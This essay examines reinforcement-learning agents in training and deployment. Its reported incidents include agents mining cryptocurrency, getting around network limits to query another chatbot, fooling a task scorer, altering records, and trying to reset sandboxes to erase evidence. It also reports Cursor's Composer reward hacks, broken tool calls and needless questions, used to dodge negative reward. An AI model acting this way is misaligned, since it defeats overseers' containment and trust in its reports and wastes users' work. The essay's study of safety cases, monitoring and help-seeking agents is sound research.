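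Reward hacking explains little here, because mining would not have raised a task's score. Mining could have been reinforced by accident in rollouts that succeeded for other reasons, but it should have been discouraged about as much in rollouts that failed. Goal pursuit could explain some of the network access. It would explain the mining only if the agent was pursuing a goal that money or computing power would help it reach, and *Let It Flow* reports no such goal. Rare sampling best fits the case as a whole, though data on how often these behaviors occurred at different stages of training could easily overturn that judgment.

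The criterion cannot be applied to the September incident, because OpenAI stopped the training before anyone could see whether the act would fade or recur. The act itself suggests goal pursuit, because asking another chatbot for help is a familiar way to get past a difficulty and only the route to the chatbot was unusual. But a random search for a gap that happened to succeed would look much the same from outside. In either case, the danger is greater in training than in an evaluation. If the chatbot's answer had improved the agent's score and the run had continued, the next update would have made the whole sequence more likely, including the step that got around the network restrictions.

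The July incident is the most informative because the message board gave the agents a shared record of what had failed. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply after the agents had found nothing there that would help them fool the scorer. This drop could reflect novelty seeking, but goal-directed agents would also abandon a method that didn't work, and many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same time.

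Other evidence clearly suggests that the agents were pursuing a goal. They kept the same aim for days while switching between attempts to replace their targets, alter their records and interfere with the grading. They also put considerable effort into trying to trigger resets of their own sandboxes that would erase evidence against them, despite what METR calls a long history of failures. An agent attracted by novelty should have stopped after the first few failures.

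The remaining explanations are reward hacking and goal pursuit, which largely coincide in this case because the goal was to obtain a passing score without doing the task. They differ in where that goal came from. The agents may have learned in training that fooling a scorer earns reward, or they may have been determined to finish their tasks and found no honest way to do it.

Some evidence suggests a learned habit. METR, citing an OpenAI presentation, reports that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report published by DT Next, counts about a dozen incidents at OpenAI. It quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, blaming "sloppy model training practices" for the models' tendencies. This is an informed critic's opinion,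 not the result of an investigation.

Other failures at OpenAI look more like plain persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during internal use. It explains that the persistence that helps such a model solve hard problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, interprets the episode as a model getting around restrictions to complete its task. An agent can be persistent in this way without preferring unfamiliar methods. If the familiar ones are blocked and it doesn't give up, it will eventually try unfamiliar ones.

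Only an investigation of the training itself could settle how much of this misbehaviour came from reinforcement learning. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it, and whether it emerged suddenly. METR's agreement with OpenAI on the July incident excluded those questions.

### Safety cases for training runs

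OpenAI now proposes that developers make a safety case before they start or continue a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, as used in other industries, as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a training run, one objective might be that no rollout affects anything outside its sandbox. The argument would explain why the barriers are sufficient, the evidence would include attempts to break them, and the scope would specify the model and environments covered.

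OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because the way new abilities appear in AI models makes the models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

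Developers should find and repair flawed tasks, by hand and with the help of AI agents, so that training doesn't reinforce reward hacking. They should adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which a run may not go ahead. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions.

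Developers should next improve containment by strengthening both the sandbox and the computer systems that host it, and by having models from the current training run attack them to find gaps. They should also test every service the agent could reach, including stores of downloaded material, because the agents in the July incident communicated through a shared service of this kind. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them afterwards.

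The third part is a live monitoring system, which should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible and alert a person on call. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's rules for making decisions about training runs. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on the flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Leaders in charge of training are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. OpenAI should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem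 might invalidate the case.

After a serious incident, investigators should run two kinds of experiment to test the four explanations. In an ablation, they repeat the training without one part of it, such as a suspect set of tasks, and see whether the behaviour disappears. In a resampling experiment, they restart the model many times from the same point and count how often it repeats the behaviour. If it tries to get past a barrier in 90 of 100 restarts, a rare sample is no longer a plausible explanation. If it does so once in 100,000, a firm goal is unlikely. The ROME case lacks both kinds of evidence.

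The company should also publish its findings and promptly tell affected outsiders. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models. Otherwise its misaligned behavior could persist in a successor after the developers shut it down.

OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI writes that it now uses safety cases and trains frontier models without live internet access. Several layers of isolation separate the models from the outside, and the company has its strongest models continually try to break through them. It cites the July incident as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone.

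Monitoring can limit the damage from an escape, but it is usually too slow to prevent an irreversible act. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after the company's monitoring system flagged something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. By November, according to IT之家, the company could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A deletion command takes less than a second, so preventing acts like that still depends on what the agent can reach and what it chooses to do.

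The vetoes and dissenting reports also depend on managers willing to delay a run. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees warned executives about inadequate monitoring months before the July attack, and that the executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. A written procedure makes such a warning harder to ignore, but the people who can veto a run still work for the company that wants the run completed.

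On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits that would also apply to its competitors, partly because pausing alone had put it at a disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

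## Learning that continues during deployment

A sandbox protects outsiders only while an agent trains inside it. Most AI systems stop learning when developers release them, but some agents now keep learning while people use them, so a failed trial can damage someone's work. Cursor's coding agent Composer learns this way, but its training drifted toward avoiding difficult work, not toward novelty. TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single research problem, comes much closer to classical optimism, but its failed trials do no lasting damage.

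### Three ways to learn after release

A model with frozen parameters can still adapt to the text in its context, which for an agent includes the results of its earlier actions. A developer can also collect feedback from live use and retrain the model periodically. In test-time training, the model's parameters change while it works on one problem.

| | Adapting in context | Retraining on live use | Test-time training |
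|---|---|---|---|
| What explores | Sampling from a frozen model | Sampling from the current version, across all its users | Sampling, sometimes with a novelty bonus |
| Who pays for a bad trial | The user | The user whose task went wrong | Whoever runs the search, mainly in computing time |
| What a reset restores | The model's starting state, but not the user's files | An earlier version of the model, but not the users' files | Everything, if trials have no outside effects |

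A frozen model that adapts in context loses what it learned from an accident when its context is cleared. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and the user complains, it may be careful for the rest of the session, but the same model can make the same mistake for the next user. Notes that carry over between sessions would preserve the lesson, but they would also preserve any way the agent had found around a barrier, as the message board did in the July attack.

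### Cursor's live training of Composer

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that simulated programming sessions reproduce a user's computer well but the user badly. Cursor therefore trains Composer live on the reactions of real users.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the model's parameters. It runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if it doesn't do significantly worse on any of them. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is updating. Data from earlier versions would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

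Cursor tested the result by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

This procedure doesn't reward Composer for trying something new. Composer explores passively, and a frozen model would expose users to the same rare actions at the same rates. With live training, however, a harmful action that happens to please a user could become more common within hours. A single instance should have little effect, because the feedback is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make any progress. A behavior that recurs across thousands of interactions can change the model much more.

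### Two ways of avoiding blame

Jackson and colleagues report two reward hacks. In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained such a call, so Composer avoided a negative reward.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task one time in five. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. When honest attempts fail, training makes them less likely, and part of their lost probability shifts to the broken call, which is never penalized. The broken call can therefore become more likely without being rewarded directly. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

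In the second, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

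Composer's reward overvalued not attempting a task, unlike R-max, which overvalues actions it has not tried. Broken calls and needless questions waste a user's time but seldom destroy anything. Composer's behaviour also tended to narrow during simulated training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that stopped using any tool except the terminal, and reports that developers added rewards for better behaviour when they saw such patterns.

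Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when the agent has not helped them. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less so for the deleted backups in the earlier example, which one user in a hundred finds missing, perhaps weeks later. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Live training can therefore penalize some harm that would go unnoticed in a discarded sandbox, but only after a user has suffered it, and only if it appears before the feedback is collected.

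Frequent updates could also weaken a KL penalty. If Cursor measured drift from the previous version each time, a week of five-hour cycles would replace the reference policy about 33 times. By the earlier result on replacing the reference policy, 33 fully optimised rounds on the same reward would equal one round with a penalty 33 times weaker. Live updates are much smaller than fully optimised rounds, but the model could still drift far from the original while each update looked harmless.

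### How TTT-Discover searches

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use TTT-Discover to seek one excellent solution to one problem, regardless of how good the model's average attempt is. They train a small set of parameters added to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps.

At each step, the program picks eight earlier solutions from an archive, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve on each. A verifier scores all 512 attempts. The best ones go into the archive, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A full run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500.

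Training uses the entropic objective, which emphasises the best outcomes. A strong fixed emphasis made early training unstable, and a weak one left almost nothing to learn from later. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust the emphasis for each group of 64 attempts so that the KL divergence between the attempts' weights and equal weights is ln 2. If one attempt scores far above 63 others that all score the same, it gets about 31% of the total weight, or 20 times an equal share.

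The optimism is in the rule for choosing which earlier solutions to build on. The program prefers solutions with a high value of

$$Q(s) + c\,R\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from solution *s* has reached, or the reward of *s* itself if the program has not yet built on it. *R* is the range of rewards in the archive, and $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher. An expansion is one group of attempts from a starting solution. *T* is the number of expansions so far, and $n(s)$ is the number that started from *s* or its descendants. The constant *c* is 1.

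Suppose that after 80 expansions the archive holds 100 solutions with rewards from 0 to 1. The top solution has a best result of 0.90 after 20 expansions and a bonus of 0.0085, so it scores about 0.91. The eleventh-best solution has a reward of 0.80 and no expansions. Its bonus is 0.16, so it scores 0.96 and is expanded first. As in UCB1, an untried option can rank above one with a higher known reward.

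The bonus is still more selective than R-max. An unexpanded solution ranked 91st, with a reward of 0.3, would get a bonus of only 0.018. The rule also selects starting points only from solutions that the verifier has already scored, and the model then produces new candidates by ordinary sampling. A KL penalty, with a strength of 0.1 on most problems, discourages drift from the model as it was before the run.

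### Results in mathematics and kernel engineering

In mathematics, the clearest gain was on Erdős' minimum overlap problem, which concerns how evenly a list of whole numbers can be split into two sets. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound on a constant from 0.380924 to 0.380876. AlphaEvolve, which searches with a frozen model, set the earlier record and had improved on the best human result by only 0.000003. gpt-oss-120b and the number of attempts account for part of TTT-Discover's gain, since 25,600 independent samples without any learning reached 0.380906. TTT-Discover also improved a bound on an autocorrelation inequality, from 1.50314 to 1.50287, but missed the record on another.

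Kernels are small programs that run on graphics processors. In a past competition to speed up an operation used in predicting protein structures, the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds on an H100 processor, and TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161. On an A100, the best human entry took 4,531 microseconds, and TTT-Discover's kernel took 2,198. In a second kernel competition, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry.

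Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the H100 task to see which ones mattered. The times below come from their own evaluator.

| Training objective | Starting points | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjusted | Chosen with the novelty bonus | 1,203 |
| Entropic, adjusted | Usually the best so far, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| Average reward | Chosen with the novelty bonus | 1,986 |
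| No training | Chosen with the novelty bonus | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted | No reuse of earlier solutions | 5,274 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference. Replacing the novelty bonus with occasional random choices made results only about 10% worse. Part of that difference could be luck, because each figure is the best result of a run. But in early experiments on other problems, too little exploration did more harm.

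This amount of optimism is tolerable because a failed candidate has no lasting effect. Each candidate is a piece of code or a mathematical construction, which the verifier runs with a time limit and scores 0 if it is invalid. If the candidates were settings for a live database and one in 1,000 corrupted it, a full run would corrupt it about 26 times.

A verifier can also miss faults in the winning solution. The competition's organisers praised the fast kernel but warned that its low-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads. Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly warn that although their best algorithm for cleaning up genetic data excels on a benchmark, its results may not be biologically valid.

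### A bonus for the model's own uncertainty

A follow-up called UG-TTT brings the pull toward the unknown into the training update itself. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, train five small sets of added parameters, known as adapters, on top of one frozen model. They measure disagreement at each token by

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k),$$

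where $p_k$ is the distribution that adapter *k* gives for the next token, $\bar p$ is the average of the five and *H* is entropy.

If all five adapters give two tokens equal probability, the average and each adapter have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the disagreement is zero. If three adapters are certain of one token and two are certain of the other, the average has an entropy of 0.67 nats and each adapter has none, so the disagreement is 0.67. An entropy bonus would be almost the same in both cases. Disagreement, like classical optimism, distinguishes a gap in the model's knowledge from a choice that is open.

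For each rollout, the method averages the adapters' disagreement over the 7% of tokens where it is highest. It then measures how many standard deviations this average is from the group's mean and adds a multiple of the result to the rollout's advantage. The bonus scales with the typical size of the group's advantages, so it is zero if all the rollouts score the same. But it can turn a small negative advantage positive. If the typical size is 1 and the bonus weight is 0.1, a rollout with an advantage of −0.1 and a disagreement two standard deviations above average ends up at +0.1. Training then reinforces a rollout that scored slightly below average, because the adapters disagreed about it.

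Riaz and colleagues compared the method with their own runs of TTT-Discover on four mathematical problems, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The method's best reward was slightly higher on three problems, for instance 2.6359 versus 2.6302 on packing circles into a square, and slightly lower on the fourth. The model also kept using a wider range of algorithms. Without a term that forces the adapters apart, they became nearly identical within two epochs and the bonus disappeared.

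These gains are weak evidence because they come from a single random seed. The researchers also switched off one feature, which cuts reasoning short when the adapters agree, on two problems where it had lowered the score. On one of them it had lowered the score by 0.0148, far more than the reported gain of 0.0031. With the default settings, the method would have improved scores on only two of the four problems. Disagreement between the adapters also measures uncertainty about what to write next rather than about what an action will do. On a server, they could all assign high probability to a command even though none of them has learned its consequences.

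### Pessimism about the unknown

These discovery methods depend on harmless trials. Without them, a learner faces what Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the Heaven or Hell problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in this situation without further assumptions. Theorists have therefore studied agents that can ask a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, to show what it would do.

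Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reverse the rule of Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent. Their pessimistic agent assigns a probability to each model of the world it considers possible. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, say 95%, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

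In the trap example, the agent that weighs probabilities takes the untried action if *p*, the chance that the action is good, is above 0.7. The pessimist takes it only if *p* is above 0.95, because below that the trap remains among the models it considers. At *p* = 0.96 it ignores the trap and takes the action, so even the pessimist is ruined one time in 25. Raising the 0.95 threshold reduces the danger but makes the agent more timid. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

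A pessimistic agent acting alone would learn little, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. At each step, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

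Their safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any event within a chosen limit of complexity, designers can set the agent's pessimism high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes the event for the first time. They don't need to describe the event to the agent. This directly addresses dangerous novelty. The agent is pessimistic about how the world works, whereas the pessimistic imitator is cautious about what a demonstrator would do.

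The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the models the agent considers. It also stops covering an event once the mentor has caused it. The agent cannot run in practice because it would have to keep track of a vast or infinite set of possible worlds.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that uses no model of the world. At each step, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these chances over all its steps. The agent never sees the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe minus its own.

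They first prove that asking a mentor is not enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides all situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, the agent can ask 1,000 questions, and no single mistake has more than a one in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000, because the small risks add up.

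The positive result needs two more assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Using the mentor's answer from a similar situation must also add a risk no greater than a constant times the distance between the two situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally queries the mentor at random, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. Before acting, it finds the nearest situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it queries the mentor. Over time, both the regret and the share of steps with a query fall to zero.

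How fast they fall depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over *T* steps, and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give the following figures.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
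| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are worst-case upper limits, so a real agent might need far less help. But they provide no useful assurance for an agent whose situations take hundreds of numbers to describe.

The 2025 paper extends the result to cover earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe, in environments with irreversible actions and no restarts. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but acts independently. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor reaches Heaven fails by this standard, though asymptotic optimality would count it as a success. The agent's performance only approaches the mentor's, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor performs poorly.

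### Whether either approach suits a language model agent

Neither algorithm can run on a language model agent as it stands. Local generalization is especially hard to satisfy with text, because two deletion commands can differ by one character even though one removes temporary files and the other removes the only copy of a customer's data. A useful measure of distance would have to reflect what each command deletes. Plaut and colleagues require only that some suitable representation exist, and suggest that a detector for unfamiliar inputs could supply the distance. Such a detector would have to compare whole situations, because an agent whose mentor has approved deletion only in temporary folders should ask before deleting anything elsewhere, even if the command is familiar.

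Human attention is another constraint. An agent that makes 200 tool calls per task and asks about 10% of them interrupts someone 20 times. A programmer watching the agent might accept that for a delicate job, but a company with 1,000 agents would face 20,000 questions for each round of tasks. Asking only before irreversible actions would reduce the number, if the agent could recognise them. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), agents in simulated control tasks learn to detect and avoid states they cannot leave, and request help if they enter one. Help at that point is useful if a person can undo what happened, for example by putting a fallen object back on the table, but not if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

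The closest test on language models replaces the mentor with the option to quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to quit when they lacked confidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, explicit instructions to quit raised safety by 0.40 on average (0.64 for proprietary models) and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. This suggests that frozen models can already use some sense of their own uncertainty with little loss of helpfulness. But the test ran in ToolEmu, which imitates tools instead of running them, and quitting does not teach the agent what it should have done.

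Adapters like those in UG-TTT could in principle provide a warning signal. A developer could reverse the sign of the exploration bonus, so that disagreement among the adapters makes the agent ask for help instead of exploring. This signal would miss any danger that all the adapters fail to detect, which is likely to happen often when they share one base model.

Composer's needless questions show another problem. In both theoretical schemes, a fixed rule decides when to ask, and the agent cannot earn reward by changing it. A language model trained on users' reactions learns when to ask from the same reward as everything else. It may ask to avoid blame if questions carry no penalty, and guess when it should ask if the penalty is too large. A developer who wants the model to ask when an action is dangerous, and not otherwise, would have to prevent that reward from changing the rule for asking,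 for instance by having a separate program stop the agent before any deletion it cannot reverse.
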